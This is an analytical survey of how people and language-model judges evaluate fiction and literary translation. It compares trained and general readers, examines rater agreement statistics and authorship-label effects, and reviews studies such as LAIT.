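Perhaps raters who see several versions better appreciate a translator's less literal choices, which fits the earlier finding that less expert raters underrate free translations. But this is one human translation in one language pair, and it moved from fifth to third by passing two systems that had been within a point of it. The comparison didn't make the human text look far better than the machine translations.

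The same may not hold for stories. The translators had a source text, a scale with descriptions and years of experience, all of which limit how far a neighbouring text can sway them. Karpinska and colleagues' crowd workers had only the two labels at the ends of the scale. The teachers' ratings suggest that the display corrected the workers' scores instead of distorting them, because the teachers found even larger gaps without it. But the teachers, too, had seen the better writing first.

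A researcher who worries about showing human and machine texts on the same screen can still include both in each rater's workload. WMT did this in 2025, when each task took about an hour and contained output from several systems. Every annotator also completed one task in common, which let the organisers estimate how strict each annotator was. For short stories, this would need raters who read more than one or two, since a crowd worker who leaves after a single story never rates both a human and a machine one.

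### What the rating is still good for

When the best machine texts are as good as the human one, rating the human text no longer shows how much room there is for improvement, but it can still be used to check the raters. Three groups of teachers easily separated Reddit stories from GPT-2's. If a group of raters can't do the same, there is little reason to trust its judgement of two current models that differ much less. This check requires a text whose quality the researcher knows in advance, so an old, weak system may now be as useful to include as a human writer.

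Rating the human-written text also helps readers judge how large a difference between two systems is. A gap of 0.2 points between two story generators is hard to interpret on its own, but it means more if the same raters scored a professional writer 0.3 points above the better generator than if they scored the writer 2 points above it.

A single human text is an unreliable basis for either purpose, because its writer may be good or poor. Zellers and colleagues could say that their best model was far from human level because they knew how often one person's advice beat another's. The story studies by Karpinska and colleagues and by Chhun and colleagues each used one human story per prompt, so they could not compare human writers in this way, and a machine story that beats the human one may only be better than a poor writer's story.

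## Trained writers and ordinary readers judging fiction

To get stronger human texts than Reddit stories, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers for *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. All but one held or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the American graduate degree in creative writing. The writers later judged each other's work against a machine's, and 516 general readers with college degrees, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, judged the same texts. The study can therefore show how much judgments of fiction depend on who makes them.

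### Imitating famous authors

Each writer chose a well-known author, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, and wrote up to 450 words in that author's style for $75, with no time limit. The brief contained 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of a real passage, from which the writer had to write a new version. The summary for Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, described a narrator who keeps replaying news footage of the September 11 attacks. Three writers imitated each of 50 authors, producing 150 passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same briefs, and the researchers paired each human passage with a machine passage imitating the same author.

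Three trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair without knowing who or what had written the passages. To judge quality, they saw only the pair and chose the better-written passage. To judge style, they also saw the real author's passage and chose the closer match. They had to explain each choice, and the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a pair or had a chatbot write their explanations. This round and a second one, which used specially trained models, produced 10,920 judgments in total.

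The task is more constrained than inventing a story because the brief specifies what happens, though not how to tell it. The readers were not given a list of faults to look for.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The ratio divides the odds of readers choosing the AI passage by the odds of their choosing the human one, so 1 means no preference, below 1 means readers preferred the human writer, and above 1 means they preferred the AI.

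| Odds ratio (share of choices that went to the AI) | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Prompted models, style | 0.16 (29%) | 1.06 (51%) |
| Models trained on the author's books, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| Models trained on the author's books, style | 8.16 (74%) | 16.65 (80%) |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage 70% of the time, the odds are 0.7/0.3 for the AI passage and 0.3/0.7 for the human one, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 5.4. The percentages in the first two rows come from the same arithmetic. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that trained readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this an eightfold preference for the human passages, but trained readers chose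 those a little under three times as often as the AI passages.

Even so, the two groups reached opposite verdicts on the quality of the same passages. Trained readers also agreed with each other more about quality (κ = 0.41) than general readers did (κ = 0.08). These values imply that two trained readers chose the same one in roughly three-quarters of pairs of passages, and two general readers in only a little over half.

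General readers outside this sample also seem to lean slightly towards AI writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's.

### After training on an author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o for each author, training it further on these examples to turn a summary into the author's own passage. They left the passages that the human writers had worked from out of the training.

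Trained readers now preferred the AI passages too, narrowly on quality and clearly on style. General readers preferred them by wider margins on both.

The trained readers' agreement on quality rose to a κ of 0.67, although their overall preferences were closer to an even split than before. They largely agreed about which pairs the AI had won and lost, unlike the raters who split evenly over news summaries. Their agreement on style fell slightly, from 0.58 to 0.54, so showing them the real author's passage didn't reliably increase agreement.

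The result supports only a narrow conclusion. Each fine-tuned model wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with all three human passages for that author. The 90 pairs therefore contain 30 machine texts, and an unusually good one counts three times. The researchers also trained each model on everything the author had published, but gave the writers 20 excerpts. Because the writers were imitating someone else, the study doesn't show how readers would compare a machine's story with one that an MFA graduate wrote in their own voice. It also doesn't show how readers would judge either over a whole plot.

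The reason the trained readers changed their minds is only partly clear. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained readers liked a text less the higher its AI-detection score, while general readers were much less sensitive to this. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to fine-tuning removing quirks such as clichés, but clichés accounted for only 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and trained readers' choices, and all three features they measured accounted for 25.4%.

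### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) used the same 28 writers and writing task, with 131 general readers, so it isn't an independent confirmation. A majority vote of three trained readers or five general readers decided each pair. Trained readers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, but preferred the AI passage in 62.2% after the models were fine-tuned.

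The first figure is probably no stronger than the 2025 result, because three independent readers who each prefer the human passage 73% of the time will produce a human majority in about 82% of pairs. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also say that general readers consistently preferred AI writing. With the prompted models, however, the majority favoured the AI on quality in only 56% of 150 pairs, which is too close to half to rule out chance, and slightly favoured the human passage on style. The 2025 study, which had 19 general readers per pair, is better evidence that such readers lean towards AI writing.

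The 2026 study also analysed why readers chose as they did. General readers mostly praised passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One complained about the unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is famous for them. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for general readers, and more often pointed to particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, imagery and what a character wants.

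Sometimes readers noticed the same thing and valued it differently. In one pair of passages, a trained reader praised the idiosyncratic voice and internet slang of one for making its main character believable. A general reader found that passage too conversational, had to reread it, and chose the plainer one.

The researchers later interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which passages were the AI's. Each writer received 15 pairs in advance. In ten, a rater had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in five, the writer had chosen the AI passage. One writer admitted judging mainly on readability and worried about having picked the easier passage over the more distinctive one. If so, trained readers sometimes used the same standard as general readers. But the interviews covered only pairs in which the AI passage had been preferred, so they show how writers explain such choices,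 not how often they would change them.

### Different readers or different stories

Other comparisons of human and machine fiction also contradict each other. *The Reader is the Metric* tests whether different kinds of reader explain this, using 1,471 stories and the judgments of 101 readers from five earlier datasets. In four of them, the share of comparisons that favoured the AI varied enormously:

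| Readers | Human writers | Machine writers | AI preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small model fine-tuned on the task | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 critics, editors and teachers | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 writing professors, agents and trained authors | Authors from *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

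The fifth dataset consists of the crowd workers' ratings from Chhun and colleagues' study.

The researchers measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and how much the mood changes. For each reader, they trained a program to predict from these features which of two stories the reader would prefer, and noted which features the predictions relied on most. They then sorted the readers into two groups by those features, without using any information about expertise.

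Most of the business students and crowd workers were in one group, whose preferences depended mainly on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. Most of the critics and professional writers were in the other, whose preferences depended more on the range of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in mood. The literature students were split between the two.

That fits the idea of two kinds of reader, but in the table, the writers change whenever the readers do. A feature can help predict a reader's choices only if it varies among the stories that reader saw. Critics who compared Pron with GPT-4 might seem to care about sentence rhythm only because Pron's rhythm differs from GPT-4's. The literature students are the best evidence against this objection, since they all judged stories from the same set of 65 and still fell into both groups. But there were only ten of them, and with two raters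 per story, there is little data on each student.

The 2025 study by Chakrabarty and colleagues is a cleaner comparison because trained writers and ordinary readers judged the same pairs. It suggests that the kind of reader matters most when the machine's text is fluent but full of clichés. With the fine-tuned models, both groups preferred the same side and differed only in the size of that preference.

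Different readers also seem to agree when the gap in quality is wide enough. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, asked people employed in creative writing to compare possible next chapters for recently published novels. In early trials the raters almost always preferred the real chapter to one by a small language model, so the researchers left the human text out of the main comparison. Agreement was only fair when raters compared machine-written chapters with each other.

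### Noise to remove or taste to keep

Low agreement about fiction has two common explanations. The first is that a story has a quality careful readers would agree on, and individual scores scatter around it. If so, researchers should screen raters, sharpen the questions and average the scores. The second is that readers report their judgments accurately but value different things, in which case averaging may produce a verdict that nobody holds. For example, if we gave the two groups in the 2025 study equal weight, the prompted AI would win about 42% of the choices on quality, which describes neither the trained readers (27%) nor the general ones (57%).

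Some of the disagreement is certainly noise, like the slips that the English teachers corrected when they rescored stories. The general readers' κ of 0.08 is also consistent with a lot of guessing. If 14% of them always chose the AI passage and the rest chose at random, the AI would win 57% of choices, which is the share it won. A real preference in a small minority could therefore produce the overall lean towards AI, which Chakrabarty and colleagues argue shows a distinct preference and not mere noise.

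Better questions can make ratings somewhat more reliable. Raters in *Retell, Reward, Repeat* judged how a plot was built, such as whether it was complete, instead of qualities such as surprise. The reliability of their averaged scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.67 across questions, compared with an average of 0.40 for the six qualities that Chhun and colleagues used. The improvement is modest, since the stories and raters were different and the question about logic was no more reliable than the earlier ones.

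Readers may disagree about fiction because their tastes differ. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven people compare pairs of stories for psychological depth. They agreed little, although most rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 and only one thought tiredness would have changed any answers. Their comments on four pairs showed them applying different standards, but they converged on a fifth pair, where one story was clearly better. However, these pairs are selected examples, and confident people can still be careless.

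Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, ran a stronger test, though on business ideas rather than fiction. Experts scored about 300 machine-written product ideas on six qualities, such as originality and market size. Their agreement, measured by α, was often close to zero and sometimes negative. Language models then predicted each expert's scores from a few examples, and their predictions were generally closer when the examples were that expert's own earlier scores than when they were other experts' scores. Pure noise can't be predicted, so each expert must have been following a fairly stable standard.

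That standard may partly be strictness, since a model that adjusts for how rarely an expert gives top marks will predict that expert's scores better, even if it captures nothing about their taste. Hirota and colleagues also argue that experts agreed more about which ideas were strong than about exact scores. They measured this by the overlap between the ideas that two experts each scored above their own median. If two people each picked half the ideas at random, the overlap would be about 0.33, and several of the reported values are not far above that.

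Showing readers the same pairs again a few weeks later would be a direct way to separate the two explanations. Readers who changed their choices would be adding noise, while those who repeated their choices but still disagreed with each other would have different tastes.

### How an average can work when individuals disagree

In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) needed human ratings to find out whether models write worse stories when a user reveals the requirements one at a time. One brief asked for a story about an android on a spaceship who believes she is the last human alive, told in the second person, containing the phrase "cold silicon dawn" and ending in a room of sleeping children. Six models each wrote one version from the whole brief and another over five to nine turns of conversation.

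Three unpaid volunteers scored 100 of the resulting stories (50 pairs) from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The language models Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra did most of the automated scoring.

| Quality | Agreement between raters (α) | Correlation of automated scores with the raters' average | Raters' preference for the whole-brief version (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
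| Structure | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Fit to genre | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Characters | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Originality | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

The raters hardly agreed about originality (α = 0.04). Two raters' scores for the same story were about a point apart on average and matched exactly only 30% of the time. Even so, the average scores showed a clear effect on structure, with the whole-brief version scoring higher in 35 of 50 pairs and lower in ten. The effects on characters and originality were too small to distinguish from chance.

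An average can be useful even when the individual scores aren't, because errors that point in different directions partly cancel out. If r is the reliability of one rater and k is the number of raters, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of their average:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If we use κ as a rough estimate of r in the 2025 study, the average judgement of three trained readers (κ = 0.41) has a reliability of 1.23/1.82, or 0.68. For nineteen general readers (κ = 0.08), the reliability is 1.52/2.44, or 0.62. The average of a large group that barely agrees can therefore be almost as reliable as that of a small group that agrees moderately well.

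For originality in Singh and colleagues' study, the formula gives only 0.10, so no other set of scores should correlate with the average at much more than 0.32, the square root of 0.10. The automated scores correlated with it at 0.44. This may be luck, since the uncertainty range runs from 0.27 to 0.58, but a more likely reason is that α treats a difference in strictness as disagreement. The same three people scored every story, so a strict rater lowered all the averages equally and left the order of the stories unchanged.

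Averaging ratings removes errors that vary from person to person, but not a standard that the group shares. Adding another thousand general readers to the 2025 study would make the estimate of their preference more precise, but wouldn't move that estimate towards the trained readers' view. An average is useful only if researchers have decided whose opinion to measure.

### Language models as judges of fiction

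Singh and colleagues' own check gives less reason to replace the raters with a language model than correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 might suggest. They had a model compare 30 pairs of stories directly. It favoured the same version as a human rater on 63% of pairs when the question was which story followed the brief better, and on 40% when the question was which was better written. Only one person judged each pair, so some of that gap may come from the human ratings.

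All of these stories were also machine-written, so the comparison couldn't show whether a model scores machine writing higher than human writing. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested this with 100 Reddit stories and 100 stories by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people and Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, scored the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities. Neither the people nor the model was told where the stories came from.

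| Average score | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Llama: human stories | Llama: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |

Llama scored the AI stories significantly higher on all 11 qualities. On six of them, including creativity and originality, it gave every AI story a 5. Human ratings showed a significant difference on only two, authenticity and elaboration (how richly a story develops its idea), and the AI stories scored higher on both.

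The contrast is real but slightly weaker than Tutone and colleagues suggest. People also gave the AI stories higher averages on ten of the 11 qualities, though most of the differences could be due to chance. The study had 2.2 human ratings per story, so it could easily have missed a small preference. Some participants may also have read the human stories in machine translation, because Gemini 3 Pro had translated the Reddit stories into Italian. Participants could read in English or Italian, and 91% were native Italian speakers.

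Llama's scores for the human stories also matched people's scores poorly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Part of the mismatch must come from the small amount of human data, because no judge can closely match an average of two people who disagree. Tutone and colleagues also tested only one judge, an older model than those Singh and colleagues used.

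Other models show a similar pattern across qualities. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared seven models with five human raters on 200 very short Persian literary texts, often just one sentence long. For the human-written texts, the models' scores correlated with people's at 0.40 for originality and 0.35 for elaboration, but at 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Giving the models scored examples or letting them debate each other did not consistently help. The models seem to do best on properties that a reader can point to in the text, and worst on how the text affects the reader.

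### Yes-or-no tests of craft

If raters agree more about things they can point to, a list of specific questions might help them agree about fiction, as a catalogue of errors does for translation. In 2024, Chakrabarty and four colleagues published such a list, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, adapted from a 1960s psychological test of creative thinking. *The Reader is the Metric* describes it as 14 tests, each a yes-or-no question, under four headings: fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

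*Art or Artifice?* applied the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, a set of 14 pass-or-fail tests, to 48 stories based on 12 one-sentence plots. Each plot had one story from *The New Yorker* and one each by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Three experts judged every story, and the human stories passed far more of the tests.

Yes-or-no questions spare raters from deciding what a score of 3 means, and a failed test gives a writer more information than a low overall score. But the comparison was easy, because it set some of the world's most selectively published fiction against stories by models from 2023, and almost any sensible question would have separated them. It is less clear whether the 14 tests can separate two strong stories.

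Yes-or-no verdicts don't guarantee agreement either. The three raters in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* also gave them, and their average κ was only about 0.22. Deciding whether an ending works takes judgment, whether the answer is yes or no or a score out of 5. A reader who fails a story for a cliché can point to the phrase, but another reader may think the author used it on purpose.

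The requirements in Singh and colleagues' briefs are closer to a true checklist, since anyone can verify that a story contains "cold silicon dawn" or ends in the right room. But such checks miss much of what makes a story good. In 180 pairs, both versions met the same proportion of the requirements according to the automated scores, so they would have tied on a checklist. Yet the version written from the whole brief scored 0.24 points higher on structure, and the version written turn by turn scored 0.36 points higher on originality.

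## Readers comparing thirty-page excerpts of translated novels

Two translations of a novel have the same plot, characters and conversations, so a reader who prefers one is reacting mostly to the wording. Two stories written from the same brief can have different plots, and a reader may prefer one for its plot and the other for its prose.

Two translations of a novel share a source text, so comparing them can help explain why fiction is so hard to judge. If the main problem is that a newly written story has no source text to fix its content, readers should agree about two translations of a novel roughly as well as raters agree about two translations of a news report. If the main problem is that people want different things from prose, fixing the content shouldn't raise agreement much. Novels are also long, so readers may have the same trouble as the professional translators who had to give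 a whole article one score.

*AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) compares published human translations of 15 novels with AI translations of the same books. Its data set is called LAIT, for Literary AI Translation.

### Two ways of reading

The novels are recent and critically acclaimed, five each from French, Polish and Japanese, and include Olga Tokarczuk's *The Empusium* and Mieko Kawakami's *Sisters in Yellow*. Nearly all the English translations came out in 2025 or 2026, so the AI models are less likely to have seen them in training. Ferstler and colleagues used the opening of each book, about 7,600 words or 30 printed pages.

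Two AI agents produced the machine versions. One, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a style guide for each book, and the other, running GPT-5.4, translated the text a section at a time. The agents then reviewed and revised the sections. Ferstler and colleagues chose this method from five after six raters, five of them members of the team, compared the results on 16 other novels. It came first on five novels and the runner-up came first on four, so it was strong but not clearly the best.

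The 15 readers, hired through Upwork, said they read between 12 and 120 books a year. Each worked on two novels, and each novel had two readers. In the first stage, immersive reading, each person read one translation from start to finish in software that looked like an e-reader. They then rated the translation from 1 to 5 on four questions and guessed whether a person or a machine had produced it. After doing the same with the other translation, they chose which one they would rather continue reading.

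The second stage, close reading, began a day later. Readers now saw the two versions side by side in passages of about 300 words, highlighted good and poor wording, chose the better passage and explained why. Each reader had started with the human version for one of their two novels and with the machine version for the other.

Readers spent about four hours on each novel, roughly 1.5 on immersive reading and 2.5 on close reading, and earned $110 per novel plus a small bonus. Each reader covered two novels, which took about eight hours and paid a little over $220. Paying the readers cost about $4,000 in total, including Upwork's fees. Ferstler and colleagues replaced two people who had read too fast and written too little.

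### Nearly the same preference, 26 times as many judgments

| | Whole excerpts | 300-word passages |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 30 | 772 |
| Preferred the human translation | 19 (63%) | 522 (68%) |
| Preferred the AI translation | 11 (37%) | 250 (32%) |
| p-value | 0.148 | 0.006 |
| Both readers chose the same version | 6 of 15 novels (40%) | 246 of 386 passages (64%) |

General readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study leaned towards AI prose, but these readers leaned towards the human translations. The percentages for passages and whole excerpts are close, but only the preference for passages was significant, mostly because there were fewer judgments of whole excerpts. With 30 independent judgments, at least 21 must favour the same version for the result to be significant. If readers really preferred the human version 68% of the time, a study of that size would reach 21 a little under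 half the time.

The 772 passage judgments provide far less information than 772 independent ones would, because each reader supplied about 26 for each novel. Ferstler and colleagues' statistical model accounts for this and gives a range of 58% to 88% for the typical preference for the human version.

Memory probably matters too, because a reader choosing between whole excerpts has to compare the one they have just finished with one they finished earlier. When two passages are on the screen together, there is little to remember. One reader wrote that reading the versions separately had made "a huge, huge difference", and that the side-by-side passages showed they had guessed wrongly about which was the AI's.

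Readers also pay attention to different things. Someone absorbed in the plot may forgive a clumsy sentence that someone highlighting the text would mark, so close reading can pick up differences that wouldn't bother anyone reading for pleasure. In about half of the passages, at least one of the two readers said the versions were of similar quality but still had to choose one.

The passage judgments are therefore better evidence of whose wording is better, while the whole-excerpt judgments are better evidence of whether a reader would be worse off with the AI's book. The study found less of a difference in the whole-excerpt judgments. Readers rated the human versions significantly higher for smoothness and acceptability as a published translation, but not for immersion or wanting to read on. They gave a 4 or 5 for wanting to read on to 66% of the human versions and 54% of the AI's.

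The order of the two stages is a weakness. Every reader chose a favourite excerpt and explained the choice before seeing the passages, so some may have tried to stay consistent with that choice. A separate group that did only the close reading would show how much the order mattered.

### What fixing the content achieves

The two readers of a novel chose the same passage only 64% of the time, close to the roughly 60% that Yan and colleagues found when experts chose between two translations with the source text available. If each reader picked the human version 68% of the time at random, the two would agree on 56% of passages. Correcting for this chance agreement as κ does gives about 0.17. Ferstler and colleagues report 0.355 using AC1, which makes a smaller correction for chance here. When both readers said one version was significantly better, they chose the same one 80% of the time.

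On whole excerpts, paired readers agreed about as often as chance would predict, though fifteen pairs are too few to rule out moderate agreement. Fixing the content seems to raise fiction readers' agreement on a passage to the level of translation experts, but not to produce agreement on 30 pages.

Some disagreement came from consistent differences in taste. The two readers of *The Witcher: Crossroads of Ravens* chose the same version in only 6 of 23 passages, fewer than they would have by guessing. One comment praised the AI's older style of English, such as "Do not take offence" where the human translator had "Don't be cross", because it suited fantasy. In 19 of the 23 passages, at least one reader thought the two versions were about equally good, so a slight preference for one style could have decided the choice.

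On other novels, the readers agreed almost completely. For *Symphony of Monsters*, they agreed on 24 of 26 passages. Both readers of *Hooked*, a Japanese novel by Asako Yuzuki, favoured the AI version, choosing it in 88% of their passage judgments. The AI's share of judgments ranged from 4% to 88% across the 15 books, but was between 31% and 34% for each of the three source languages.

The readers never saw the source text, so they could judge only the English. One objected to the Latin phrase "manu militari" in the AI's version of *Symphony of Monsters* and preferred the human translator's "Roughly shoved by a man in uniform". "Manu militari" is common in French, so the AI may have kept the author's words, and a bilingual rater might have given it credit for doing so.

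### Good and bad patches in one translation

Readers highlighted more good wording in the human translations (108 words per thousand, compared with 69 in the AI's) and less poor wording (43 compared with 101). The AI's poor wording was also concentrated in some passages. Readers marked at least a tenth of the words as poor in 42% of the AI's passages, compared with 12% of the human translators' passages.

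Readers disliked phrasing like the AI's translation of a sentence from Wiesław Myśliwski's *Needle's Eye*, "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". One reader understood it but preferred the human translator's version, in which your legs "won't do what they're told to".

In 13 of the 15 novels, the amount of poor wording varied more from passage to passage in the AI translation than in the human one. Some of this difference is expected, because a text with more highlights has more room to vary. But the balance of good and poor wording also varied more in the AI translation in 12 novels.

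Uneven quality should make it harder to reach a single verdict on a text, as it did for Castilho's translators. Consistent with this, the two readers of the same excerpt agreed less about AI translations (an AC2 agreement coefficient of 0.22) than about human ones (0.62). The difference is smaller than these coefficients suggest, though, since the readers gave identical scores 32% of the time for AI translations and 38% for human ones.

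### Preferring the version they thought was human

After reading each version alone, readers correctly identified whether a human or an AI had translated it in 34 of 60 cases. After reading both, they picked out the AI translation in 17 of 30 cases, where guessing would give 15. Readers were "very" or "extremely" confident in 20 of their guesses, and eight of those were wrong. Some readers relied on misleading beliefs about AI, such as that it overuses dashes or avoids swearing.

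In 28 of the 30 comparisons, readers preferred the version they believed to be human. All 11 readers who chose the AI translation believed a person had written it. Believing that a translator is human may make a text seem better, or readers may decide which version is worse and then assume the machine produced it. One reader said they had picked the AI version "mainly because of quality differences".

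To separate the two, researchers have to control what readers believe about who wrote a text. Haverals and Martin (2025) did this in *The human-authorship halo* using Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these from the English translation and had GPT-4 write a version of each. For each pair, 556 people chose the passage that better matched the named style. Each person saw either no authorship labels, correct labels or swapped labels.

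| Labels | Share who chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped, so GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name | 61.5% |

The passages were the same in all three conditions, so the labels caused the 13.7-point gap between the last two rows. The human label mentioned Queneau, so part of the effect may be due to his fame. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only with AI models as judges.

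The effect is too small to explain the LAIT result by itself. A 13.7-point gap would turn an even choice into roughly 57% against 43%, but LAIT's readers preferred the version they thought was human 93% of the time. Most of that link between preference and guess probably comes from readers attributing the version they liked less to a machine. Any bias can't have helped the human translations much, because the readers' guesses were barely better than chance. It may have lowered agreement, since the two readers of a novel disagreed about which version was the AI's in nine of 15 cases.

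Labels seem to matter less when people can check the text against a rule. One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, and with swapped labels, which said a person had written it, only 6 of 33 did, though these numbers are small. The AI judges shifted the other way, choosing GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with correct labels and 23 of 36 with swapped labels. Across all 30 styles, the labels shifted the AI judges' choices by 34.3 points, 2.5 times as much as people's.

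### Professional translators on machine drafts

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI model improves a literary translation by revising its own draft. Four models each produced a draft and three kinds of revision for literary texts from WMT 2024, in seven language directions. Professional translators, who could see the source text, viewed four or five versions of a passage together, marked the errors in each and gave it an overall score from 0 to 100.

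Tan and colleagues also had translators compare drafts directly with revisions. They used one model, DeepSeek-V3, and collected 102 comparisons of 200- to 300-word passages translated from English into German or Spanish.

| Professional translators' choice | Draft better | Tie | Revision better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 15.7% | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| Fluency | 2.0% | 21.6% | 76.5% |
| Style and terminology | 4.9% | 29.4% | 65.7% |

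Tan and colleagues report that 98% preferred the revision for fluency, but this figure leaves out ties. Even with ties included, the preference is far clearer than it was among LAIT's readers. One reason may be that the translators answered a separate question about each quality, instead of weighing all of them in one choice.

Error marking and direct comparison produced different results on accuracy. In the error marking, simply asking DeepSeek-V3 for a better version raised its score for style and terminology by 6.6 points but lowered its accuracy score by 0.6. In the direct comparison, translators judged the revision more accurate than the draft three times as often as the reverse. The choice of languages may explain the difference, because translators favoured the revision in 37 of 40 decided comparisons on accuracy into Spanish but only 14 of 27 into German. Translators may also have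 judged smoother sentences more accurate because they found them more convincing.

The overall scores changed less than the errors did. The same revision raised DeepSeek-V3's overall score from 78.4 to 81.5. Such scores are a risky measure for long passages, as *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) warns, because raters' calibration problems get worse as texts get longer. None of the 16 sets of translations was by a person, so we can't tell whether 81.5 is close to a human translator's score. The study is good evidence of what revision changes, but not of whether readers would prefer the result to a published translation.

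*How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) did include published human translations, and found that the rating method strongly affected whether raters preferred them. The study used paragraphs of five or six sentences in four language pairs. Students who marked errors put the human translation ahead of the AI's only 42% of the time. When the same students picked the best and worst of four or five versions, they put it ahead 81% of the time. Professional translators scoring from 0 to 6 did so 94% of the time.

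Zhang and colleagues conclude that error marking is largely inadequate for literature. An awkward sentence may contain no error, and a translator's bold choice may look like an error. However, they count a method as successful when it favours the human translation, which assumes that the human version is better. That assumption seems right for most of LAIT's novels, but their criterion would have counted both readers of *Hooked* as mistaken.

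### Automatic scores that favoured the AI

Ferstler and colleagues also scored the passages with three automatic measures, none of which needs a reference text. On average, the AI translations did better than the human ones on all three. The measures correlated slightly negatively with readers' preferences, with Kendall's τ between −0.08 and −0.32.

One of the three measures, LiTransProQA, was almost bound to score the AI translations higher. It has a language model answer a list of questions about a translation's quality, and the agents that produced the AI translations had used a modified version of the same questions to decide which sections to revise. This partly explains the AI translations' near-perfect average of 0.996, against 0.920 for the human translations. The agents did not use the other two measures to guide revision, so the higher scores the AI translations received on those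 need another explanation.

In *Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026), professional literary translators marked errors in translations into Dutch and Catalan, while doctoral students with translation experience marked creative departures from the source. In one English story, Sally "had emerged" from her book. The Catalan translator wrote that she had lifted her head, while the machine translated the phrase literally.

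Automatic measures, including several that compare a translation with a reference text, correlated weakly or even negatively with the creativity scores. A language model used as a judge marked fewer errors than the professionals did in the machine translations, and more in the human ones. It also marked creative solutions as errors. The texts were only about 150 words long, but the result is consistent with LAIT, where readers rewarded wording that departed from a literal translation.

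### Openings, English and two readers

Readers saw only the start of each book, which can be misleading. One reader of *Hooked* thought the heroine seemed too nervous to be a successful businesswoman and blamed this on an AI translator. The reader later looked the book up and learned that the heroine was about to become a stalker, so the full novel would have explained her behaviour. The AI might also do worse over a full novel, where it has to keep names, jokes and voices consistent for hundreds of pages.

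The choice of books also affects the result. Gerrits and colleagues point out that WMT used stories from a fan-fiction website when it found in 2025 that the best machines matched human translators on literary texts. LAIT's novels had won critical acclaim, and their publishers had paid for professional translations. Neither set represents the ordinary commercial fiction that publishers may be most tempted to translate by machine.

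English is probably the AI's strongest language. In a follow-up, Ferstler and colleagues tested translations of two of the books into Spanish, French, Polish and Japanese with five native speakers. The readers preferred the human version in 103 of 111 passages, and four of the five identified which translation was the AI's. In Polish, the AI had written "posthumous press articles" where the human translator used the ordinary word for an obituary. Most of the readers were researchers or volunteers, not hired, and there were only one or two per language.

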